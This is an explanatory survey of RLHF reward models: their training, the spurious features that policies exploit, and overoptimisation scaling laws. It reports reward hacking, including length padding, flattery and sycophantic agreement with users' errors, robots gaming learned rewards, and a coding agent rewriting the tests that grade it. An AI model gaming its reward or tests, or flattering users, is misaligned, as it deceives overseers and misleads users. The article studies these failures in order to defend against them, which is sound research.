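# Robust task representations as a defence against reward exploitation in learned reward models

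## What is a learned reward model, and what counts as exploiting it?

A learned reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to the output of another AI system. Developers train it on human judgements about which outputs are better, then train the other system, called the policy, to produce outputs that score highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it because many tasks are easier to judge than to specify. For example, most people can pick the more helpful of two answers, even though nobody has a formula for helpfulness.

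Developers want a policy to earn a high true reward, meaning that its output does the intended task well. But training never measures the true reward; it uses a proxy reward, the number that the reward model computes. A policy exploits the reward model when it raises the proxy reward without doing the task any better. One family of proposed defences targets the reward model's internal features. If the model computed the proxy reward from features that track success at the task and little else, the policy would have less to exploit. Researchers call such a set of features a robust representation of the task.

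### The training pipeline

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set out the version of the pipeline that most later work builds on. It describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI began with GPT-3, a language model trained on internet text, and hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good responses to about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations to produce a starting policy. A policy π is a rule that gives each possible output y a probability, given a prompt x. The starting policy is also the reference policy, π_ref, and later steps measure how far training has moved the policy from it.

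Contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and every ranking breaks down into preference pairs (nine outputs make 36 pairs). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example pair from PRISM, a public dataset. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa, said how recent its knowledge was, and advised checking recent sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. The label records this choice but not the reason for it. Labels are also noisy; InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

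To learn from pairs, the reward model needs a link between scores and choices. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores imply a probability of 0.5. A score gap of 1 implies about 0.73, and a gap of 3 about 0.95. Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the labels, by minimising the pairwise loss, averaged over all pairs:

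loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the output that the judge preferred and y_l is the other one. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred output scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the loss, and a score has no meaning on its own. OpenAI chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

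The last step is optimisation, commonly done by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small. No person judges the outputs at this stage, and the 31,000 prompts InstructGPT used for it had no human labels. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Liu and colleagues point out that a larger n raises the chance of finding a good output, but also of finding one that exploits an error in the scores.

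Reinforcement learning can carry a policy a long way from the outputs that people compared, so developers usually add a restraint based on KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. This measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the reference:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

It is zero when the two distributions match. If the reference gives two answers even odds and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). The KL penalty subtracts a multiple β of this quantity from the reward, so that training maximises the average of r(x, y) minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). This objective has an exact solution:

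π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Under the formula, if the reward model overrates one output by one point, the error multiplies that output's odds relative to any other output by e, about 2.7, when β = 1. When β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or roughly 22,000. In practice, PPO only approximates this solution, and developers often stop training well before reaching it.

### The representation and the score

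Developers usually build a reward model out of a language model. They remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a small component that outputs one number. The result has two parts:

h = f(x, y) and r = g(h)

The backbone f maps the prompt and output to a representation h, which is a list of numbers. Liu and colleagues report that this list has 4,096 entries for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The head g turns h into the score, typically by a weighted sum, so nearly all the computation that distinguishes a sound argument from a bad one happens in f.

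The head can use only what h contains, so if f produces the same h for a valid proof and a convincing fake, no choice of weights in g will separate them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat this as a problem of compression, in which an evaluator reduces a rich objective to a simple score and very different behaviours end up with the same value. The opposite failure can occur when the representation holds everything relevant along with extra features, such as length and tone, because the head may put weight on those features.

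If the head is a weighted sum and the backbone is fixed, training the head amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two representations in each pair. In the South African example, that difference combines correctness, length and caution, and a single label isn't enough to determine how much each contributed to the preference. In practice, training usually adjusts the backbone too, so the features also shift towards whatever helps predict the labels.

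The "task representation" is the part of h that carries information about the task, such as whether the answer is correct and follows the instructions. Causal features are properties like these that make an output better or worse at the task. Spurious features correlate with good outputs in the training data but don't make them good.

A task representation is robust if the score computed from it tracks the causal features and stays roughly the same when only the spurious ones change. Padding the Ramaphosa answer with two empty paragraphs should not raise its score. Putting Zuma's name into the long, cautious version should lower its score. This is hard to achieve because it has to hold for the outputs a policy produces late in training, which may be out-of-distribution, that is, unlike the reward model's training data. A representation that records length does no harm as long as the head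 g ignores length, but nothing in the pairwise loss requires g to do so.

### What counts as exploitation

Reward exploitation, which most papers call reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward without doing the intended task. Formal definitions differ in how strict they are. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines hackability as a property of the reward functions. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner would prefer the bedroom and kitchen clean. The proxy is hackable even if training never finds the attic-only policy.

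*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead compares a policy's results with those of a base policy. In its traffic example, the proxy is average speed, the true reward depends on commute times, and a policy counts as reward hacking if it earns less true reward than typical human driving. This test is easier to apply, but it can miss cases where a language model improves a great deal, then loses half of the gain to padding and flattery, and is still better than where it started. The broader meaning fits reward models better because overoptimisation, the stage at which the proxy still rises while the true reward falls, can begin long before the policy is worse than its starting point.

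OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows what this problem can look like in a deployed product, where training amplified a harmless surface feature that earned reward. The feature was a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors, which grew over several generations of OpenAI's models. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality tended to score outputs containing the creature words higher than other outputs for the same problem. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI does not specify what kind of grader produced the signal, so this may not be a failure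 of a scalar reward model in particular.

Reward tampering and goal misgeneralisation are often called reward hacking too. Wang and colleagues list both among its synonyms and close relatives, but the differences between the three matter when choosing a defence.

Tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. A coding agent that rewrites the tests that grade it is tampering, and better features in a reward model would not stop it. Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the usual distinction somewhat imprecise. They also cite a robot that tricked the reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. The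 boundary between tampering and other reward hacking is not sharp here, because the robot could be said to corrupt the input or to produce a misleading picture. The boundary is much clearer for a chatbot, which can write any text but has no access to the network that scores it.

Goal misgeneralisation is a different kind of failure, because the reward can be entirely correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as competent pursuit of an undesired goal that gives good performance in training but bad performance in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game in which an agent is rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. In training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level nearly always coincide, and the agent learns to head for the end of the level. Repairing the reward would not help, because every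 reward the agent received was correct.

Reward exploitation can be distinguished from goal misgeneralisation by having careful judges rescore the outputs the policy produces during training. If the judges disagree with the reward model, the policy is exploiting it. With goal misgeneralisation, they would agree, and the problem would appear only in situations that training did not cover. The two failures are still related, since a reward model that learns to favour long outputs from labels meant to mark correct ones has made much the same mistake as the agent with the coin.

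### Learned rewards beside automatic checks

Some tasks do not need a learned reward, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run unit tests on code. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes rewards from rules and verifiers as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning, with learned reward models used for open-ended prompts. Programs cannot verify tone, helpfulness or most of what makes writing good.

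Developers in 2026 therefore combine the two, and the learned part is changing. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes a mix of rules, reward models that output a single number, and generative reward models, in which a language model evaluates the output. According to its developers, the single-number models are efficient and give a steady signal but are more vulnerable to reward hacking than the generative ones, which are noisier. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the single-number kind. For tasks that are hard to verify, its policy network also judges outputs, using rubrics (written lists of criteria). The training recipe in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives rubric scores nine times the weight of executable checks, and its developers credit the checks with reducing reward hacking.

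Rubrics make the criteria explicit, but the score remains a proxy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in its experiments that judges given the rubric preferred the model after reinforcement learning, while judges without it preferred the base model, even when the verifier was stronger. A generative reward model has no separate scoring head of the kind described above, but its output still depends on internal features, so the task information those features retain matters there too.

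Exploitation requires an output that the reward model overrates and a policy that finds it. Researchers can try to stop the reward model from overrating outputs by changing the features in h, training it against attacks, or combining several models' scores. They can also make overrated outputs harder to reach by restricting the policy, such as with a larger β or a smaller n. This doesn't require knowing where the reward model's errors are, but it also holds the policy back from outputs that really are better.

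## Why can a reward model that predicts preferences well still reward the wrong behaviour?

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out preference pairs, which is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred output the higher score. These pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. Optimisation, however, steers the policy towards any high-scoring outputs it can produce, including kinds that were rare or absent in the training data. A feature that correlated with quality in the training pairs may not correlate with it in those outputs. A reward model that relies on such a feature can rank nearly every held-out pair correctly and still give its highest scores to bad outputs.

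### A worked example: quality and length

Suppose the true reward is an answer's quality, q, and the proxy is 0.6q + 0.4L, where L is the answer's length, suitably scaled. Suppose also that L = q for every answer in the training data. On these answers, the proxy equals 0.6q + 0.4q = q, so it ranks every pair correctly. Any other proxy whose two weights are positive and sum to 1 would give the same rankings and the same pairwise loss, because the data determine the sum of the weights but not how it is divided between quality and length.

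A policy can now choose quality and length separately, with 2 units of effort to divide between them. A unit of quality takes 2 units of effort and a unit of length takes 0.1, because a language model can add words far more easily than it can make an answer more correct. Putting all the effort into quality gives q = 1 and a proxy reward of 0.6. Putting it all into length gives L = 20 and a proxy reward of 8. Any mixture falls in between, so the policy with the highest proxy reward puts all its effort into length and gets a true reward of zero.

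Reducing the weight on length makes the policy choose quality only if quality ends up with more than 20 times the weight of length, because the policy can add 20 units of length with the effort it takes to add one unit of quality. If the weights sum to 1 and w is the weight on length, the choice changes only when 20w < 1 − w, which means w must be below 1/21, or about 0.048. A weight of 0.05 is still too high, since length alone then earns 20 × 0.05 = 1 and quality alone earns 0.95.

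Real training is less extreme because a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, and a neural network's score does not necessarily keep rising with length. But the arithmetic shows how a feature with a tiny weight can dominate the reward, because its effect also depends on how easily the policy can increase it.

### What preference labels leave open

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) draws the problem as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. The causal features of a behaviour affect the true reward, which affects the preference label. Noise and bias in the human judge also affect the label. Spurious features don't affect the true reward, but they can correlate with the causal features because of a shared cause or the way the data was collected. The reward model's inputs include both kinds of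 feature, with nothing to mark which is which. In a second version of the graph, those inputs lack some causes of the true reward.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built a small test of this problem in which an agent has to reach a goal square on a grid while holding a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, still water predicts success, but the water would also settle if the agent stopped anywhere else. The researchers ran standard preference learning with five random seeds per task and found that performance depended mainly on how many of the five runs learned the spurious goal. So when the data don't distinguish between two features, which one a reward model learns can depend on chance.

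In principle, the remedy is data in which the features do not always occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call this condition "latent positivity", which means that every combination of the features that affect the reward must have some chance of appearing in the data. For example, complete answers are usually long, so the data also need some that are complete and short. No amount of data can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated features, and although the effects of strongly correlated features can be separated, doing so may take a great deal of data.

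To measure the harm, they used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, generated preference labels from it, and varied the correlation between the two features in the training data. They then tested each reward model on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative correlation.

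| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column shows the kind of accuracy that developers normally check, and it falls by less than 2 points from top to bottom, while the right-hand column falls by almost 7. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice. The reward model in this experiment had learned the wrong balance between two causal features, so a method for deleting spurious features would have had nothing to delete.

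Labellers can add another correlation, because in many datasets the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, and their aims affect both. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also like detailed answers full of jargon. They tested this confounding on a dataset in which some judges look for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When each group judged only its own type of prompt in training, all three reward models they tried did well on combinations of judge and prompt seen in training. On unseen combinations, accuracy was just below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

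### Three robots with accurate reward models

The founding study of this failure, by Tien and colleagues, used simulated robots. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth on a spoon, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers recorded 324 runs of varying quality by replacing anywhere from none to all of an expert policy's actions with random ones. They paired every run with every other, which gave 52,326 pairs, and labelled each pair using the task's known true reward. They then trained a reward model on the labelled pairs without access to the true reward, trained a policy on the reward model for a million steps, and compared it with a policy trained on the true reward.

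| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned reward's score for each policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The accuracies come from 1,770 pairs of new runs, so overfitting doesn't explain the failures. Weak reinforcement learning doesn't explain them either. The last column shows the learned reward's scores for the policy trained on the learned reward, followed by those for the policy trained on the true reward. The first policy failed but scored higher in all three tasks, so the learned reward would have given a better optimiser no incentive to switch to the second.

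In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The true reward depends only on effort and the distance to the target, so joint speed should not matter. But speed was very weakly correlated with reward in the training runs, and the reward model gave it a small positive weight. Spinning raised speed so far beyond anything in the training data that its contribution outweighed everything else. The reward model ranked an arm that only folded up below one that reached the target, but its training data included no arm that folded up and spun.

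In the Feeding task, the robot moved the spoon towards the mouth and sometimes past it, behind the person's head. In most training runs the spoon approached from the front, so the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth carried nearly the same information as the distance between them. The reward model learned to favour changing the signed difference in one direction, which brings the spoon closer until it reaches the mouth and then moves it away. The reward model therefore misused a causal feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. In the Itch Scratching task, the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch because the reward model had put weight on the movement of two joints.

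### What made the robots' rewards better or worse

Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs and the labels. The Reacher policy improved greatly when they removed distractors, their term for features that don't affect the true reward, and its performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors they left in. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the main error involved the spoon's position.

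Two kinds of label noise made the policy do far worse than it did with perfect labels, even though the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high. One simulated judge chose between runs according to Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always choosing the better run, and so mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. The other skipped any pair in which both runs were poor.

The researchers tested this with EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions and is zero when they are equivalent. In Feeding, on the states in the training data, the reward model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one trained on perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the states reached during reinforcement learning, the noisy-label model was further away (0.164 against 0.130). A larger reward model showed the same reversal compared with a smaller one. So a reward model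 could be closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the states the policy reached.

Leaving out causal features did even more damage. In one set of Feeding runs, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model had access to all the causal features, but only 4.0% of the time without information about the food. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled what was on it. The learned reward caused this drop, since a policy trained on the true reward with the same limited observations succeeded 99.0% of the time.

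The Itch Scratching task gives the best evidence that the representation matters. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, far enough from its last contact, without pressing too hard. The inputs contained everything needed to determine this, yet the policy kept failing even after the researchers added data, enlarged the reward model, removed distractors and used perfect labels. When they added one input, "scratched", which recorded whether the robot had just made a successful scratching motion, performance improved sharply. They suspect that the network had learned simple correlations that held throughout a run instead of a rule in which several variables matter only in combination. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to build robust representations, but the fix depended on knowing which feature was missing, and someone training a reward model to judge essays does not know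 that.

Another natural response is to collect labels on the policy's own behaviour. In a preliminary test, the researchers did this for 50 rounds, labelling 10 new runs from the latest policy and retraining both networks in each round. The policies remained poor, even though test error stayed very low.

The learned reward avoided this failure in HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal has to run. The true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs. With 52,326 pairs, the learned reward correctly scored the expert above the trained policy, and the paper attributes the policy's remaining weakness to reinforcement learning. All these experiments used small networks and simulated judges, so their success rates are weak evidence about language models. But because the true reward was known, the researchers could trace each failure to particular features.

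### What low error can and cannot guarantee

These reward models may not have been accurate enough. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much accuracy would be enough. It defines a reward model's error as the average gap between learned and true reward over the data distribution, divided by the range of the true reward. A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy, scaled so that the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1.

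Their central negative result applies when some policy has regret of at least L and the data rarely contain what that policy does, meaning that the total probability of its behaviour under the data distribution is less than ε. In that case, some reward model has an error below ε, but optimising it can produce a policy with regret of at least L.

Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on a bad policy's behaviour, where it gives the maximum reward. If that behaviour makes up less than a fraction ε of the data, the model's average error is less than ε times the range of the reward, because no single error can exceed that range. Yet the bad policy earns the maximum at every step, which makes it optimal under the learned reward. For example, if one answer in a thousand in the data is pure flattery, a reward model could give flattery the top score, be perfect otherwise, and have an average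 error of at most 0.1% of the reward range. It would also do well on preference pairs, because only about 1 pair in 500 would contain a flattering answer.

Better data collection cannot always prevent this. Suppose there are more than 1/ε bad policies and no two of them share any behaviour. Because probabilities sum to 1, any data distribution must give the behaviour of at least one of these policies a total probability below ε. With an error of ε = 0.1%, just over a thousand different useless answers to the same prompt would be enough.

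The same paper also proves that a small enough error does guarantee low regret if the data distribution gives every possible behaviour some probability. The less likely the rarest behaviour is, the smaller the error must be. When the policy makes a single choice, such as which answer to give, regret is at most the error divided by the probability of the rarest option. This could be a useful guarantee for a robot with ten possible actions. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10²³⁵ possible outputs of 50 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻²³⁵, and no achievable error would be small enough.

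These worst-case results prove that a bad reward model with low error can exist, while the robot experiments show that ordinary training can produce one. The worst-case results concern expected error over the whole data distribution, so a larger test set drawn from that distribution would not expose the problem.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit on testing whether removing one bias has repaired a reward model. A successful repair, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection that lowers the true reward can all produce the same results on a fixed test set, even if the testers know the true reward of every output in it. The proof keeps the reward model and test data the same and changes only the reference policy from which training starts. The result of optimisation therefore depends on the reference policy, which a test of the reward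 model alone leaves out.

Accuracy also has a simpler limitation, according to the same paper. It depends only on which of two outputs scores higher, while optimisation also depends on how much higher. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β, the strength of the KL penalty. A reward model that ranks two good answers correctly but exaggerates the gap between them will therefore count as accurate on that pair and still distort the policy.

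### Length and formatting in language models

Researchers studying language models have no list of inputs like the robot's joint speeds, and they usually have no true reward to compare with the learned one. They can still look for the same problem by checking whether a surface feature is more common in preferred answers and whether the reward model relies on that feature more than people do.

Length and formatting often correlate with human preferences. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers instruct annotators to choose more informative answers, which also tend to be longer. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes on a French website where people compare answers from two models. After adjusting for the model that wrote the answer and for other formatting, an increase of one standard deviation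 in the use of bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in the use of lists went with 6.6% higher odds. This doesn't establish that voters were responding to the bold text itself, since answers with more of it may also be better organised.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature at a time (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared people's choices with those of four reward models trained on the same public dataset. Averaged over the five features, people slightly preferred answers with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to choose answers with more of it (+0.36).

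How often the reward models contradicted the human majority varied a great deal between features. They did so more than half the time for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time for list structure, the lowest rate for any feature. The models favoured the structured answer in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs, and people often chose it too. Annotators of the original training data had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, but that figure comes from a different set of pairs, so it can't be compared directly with the 89.5%. The evidence for exaggerated preferences is therefore much stronger for jargon and vagueness than for lists, though it comes from only 100 human-judged pairs per feature.

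The longest-suspected bias in reward models is a preference for long answers, and developers have worked to remove it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them close to the state of the art, on school mathematics problems. For each problem they took an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordy version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words instead of 171. A reward model without length bias would score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often in either version. The oldest model did no better than chance with the ordinary answers but usually scored the correct one higher when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias, and were more likely to score the incorrect answer higher when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove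 the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this may have overcorrected it.

These tests measure how a finished reward model behaves, so they don't show where its bias came from. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) comes closer to showing the cause. It retrained a reward model with less weight on training pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. Accuracy rose on the hard part of RM-Bench, where length and formatting favour the wrong answer. Changing only the link between length and preference in the training data was enough to change the model's errors.

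Surface features also correlate with one another. For example, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it is 12" is both longer and more cautious than "It is 12". Fein and colleagues found that reward models penalise this caution. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the researchers added an expression of doubt to the correct answer. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length during training, answers became shorter but also more confident, and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

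### Agreement with the user

Judges may prefer sycophantic answers, which endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong. A reward model that predicts those judges' preferences perfectly will then reward sycophancy. Length is a somewhat different problem, because it can mislead a reward model even if every judge cares only about quality.

Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to factual and mathematical questions. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion, so not knowing the answer can't explain the results. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. One recent model favoured 99.6% of correct suggestions but also 58% of wrong ones. The researchers tried to remove the direction in the representation that corresponds to agreement, but they could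 not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing some agreement with correct ones or causing some other problem. Agreeing with a user who is right is part of answering well, so agreement is a spurious feature on some prompts and a causal one on others.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a reward makes a policy more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a user's mistake, and let p be the probability that the reference policy agrees with it. Under a strong KL penalty, training changes that probability by approximately

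(1/β) · p(1 − p) · (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers)

If the reference policy agrees with the mistake 20% of the time (p = 0.2), agreeing answers score 0.5 higher on average and the penalty strength β is 2, the probability of agreeing rises to about 24%. If the reference policy almost never agrees with the mistake, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the probability barely changes. With a weaker penalty, the average scores no longer reliably predict the direction of the change, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can reverse it.

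The paper attributes the gap in average scores to the labels. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the judges correctly, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the judges' log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one are positive on average. Correcting answers can still score higher on average when judges prefer agreement in most pairs, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

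To see how often this happens, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user states or defends a wrong answer. For each one, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then used best-of-n sampling with a different policy. As predicted, sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the prompts where correction did.

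## How does the damage grow as the policy is optimised harder?

Optimising a policy against a flawed reward model usually raises the true reward at first. With further optimisation, the reward model's errors begin to dominate and the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this reversal in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and several later studies copied their set-up.

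### An experiment with a known true reward

Finding the point where the true reward starts to fall requires measuring it many times during training, which would take more human judgements than is practical to collect. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy. The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement, but it makes exploitation measurable because researchers can compare the proxy and gold scores for every output.

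One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With best-of-n sampling at n = 10, a small proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 100 it picked a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, and the gold reward rose to 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, so the smooth curves below appear only in averages over many prompts.

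Gao and colleagues measured how hard they had optimised by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) for 1,000 samples and about 10 for 60,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that this formula is in general an upper bound on the divergence, and is exact only under extra conditions.

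The curves are simplest when plotted against d, the square root of the KL divergence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains why. For a small change to the policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change. The reward grows in proportion to the change itself, because the starting policy has not yet been optimised for that reward and so is unlikely to be at a peak. Reward should therefore rise roughly in proportion to d.

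### Two laws and where they peak

Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero and found that these formulas fitted the gold reward R well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α and β are fitted to each set-up, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes the gain from optimisation and β describes how quickly errors offset that gain. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training.

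The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β − β log d. Solving each gives:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α / 2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α² / 4β | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its peak gold reward of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 or about 1,400 samples. The whole gain disappears only at d = 5, a divergence of 25, which would take about 200 billion samples. With coefficients like these, best-of-n could not lose the whole gain in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the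 number of steps.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for their best-of-n law after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. When they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, the formula predicted the new results accurately. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and also for the same damage. This means that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. A policy can change a great deal in ways that affect neither reward, while a small and well-aimed change can alter its behaviour completely. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. (Nearly all these runs had no KL penalty; adding one had much the same effect as stopping early.)

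*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that as n grows in best-of-n sampling, the true reward can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The outcome at large n depends on the outputs that the proxy scores highest, because best-of-n selects from an ever smaller top fraction as n grows. If the outputs in that fraction are worse on average than those just below it, a large enough n will lower the true reward. A proxy's quality over most of its range therefore doesn't determine whether it is safe to optimise.

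### What moves the peak

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, both coefficients of the best-of-n law changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. A lower β matters a good deal under either law. In the best-of-n law, halving β doubles the peak reward and quadruples the KL divergence at which the peak occurs.

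More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but the coefficients followed no clean trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons barely lowered the validation loss, from 0.686 to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. Guessing gives 0.693.

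Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, regardless of model size and amount of data, and they found weak evidence for this. The robot experiments give one reason to doubt that this holds generally, and Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) give another in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained language models to pick the better of two stories, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Some of these judges answered immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, yet the policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so the written reasoning may not explain the difference.

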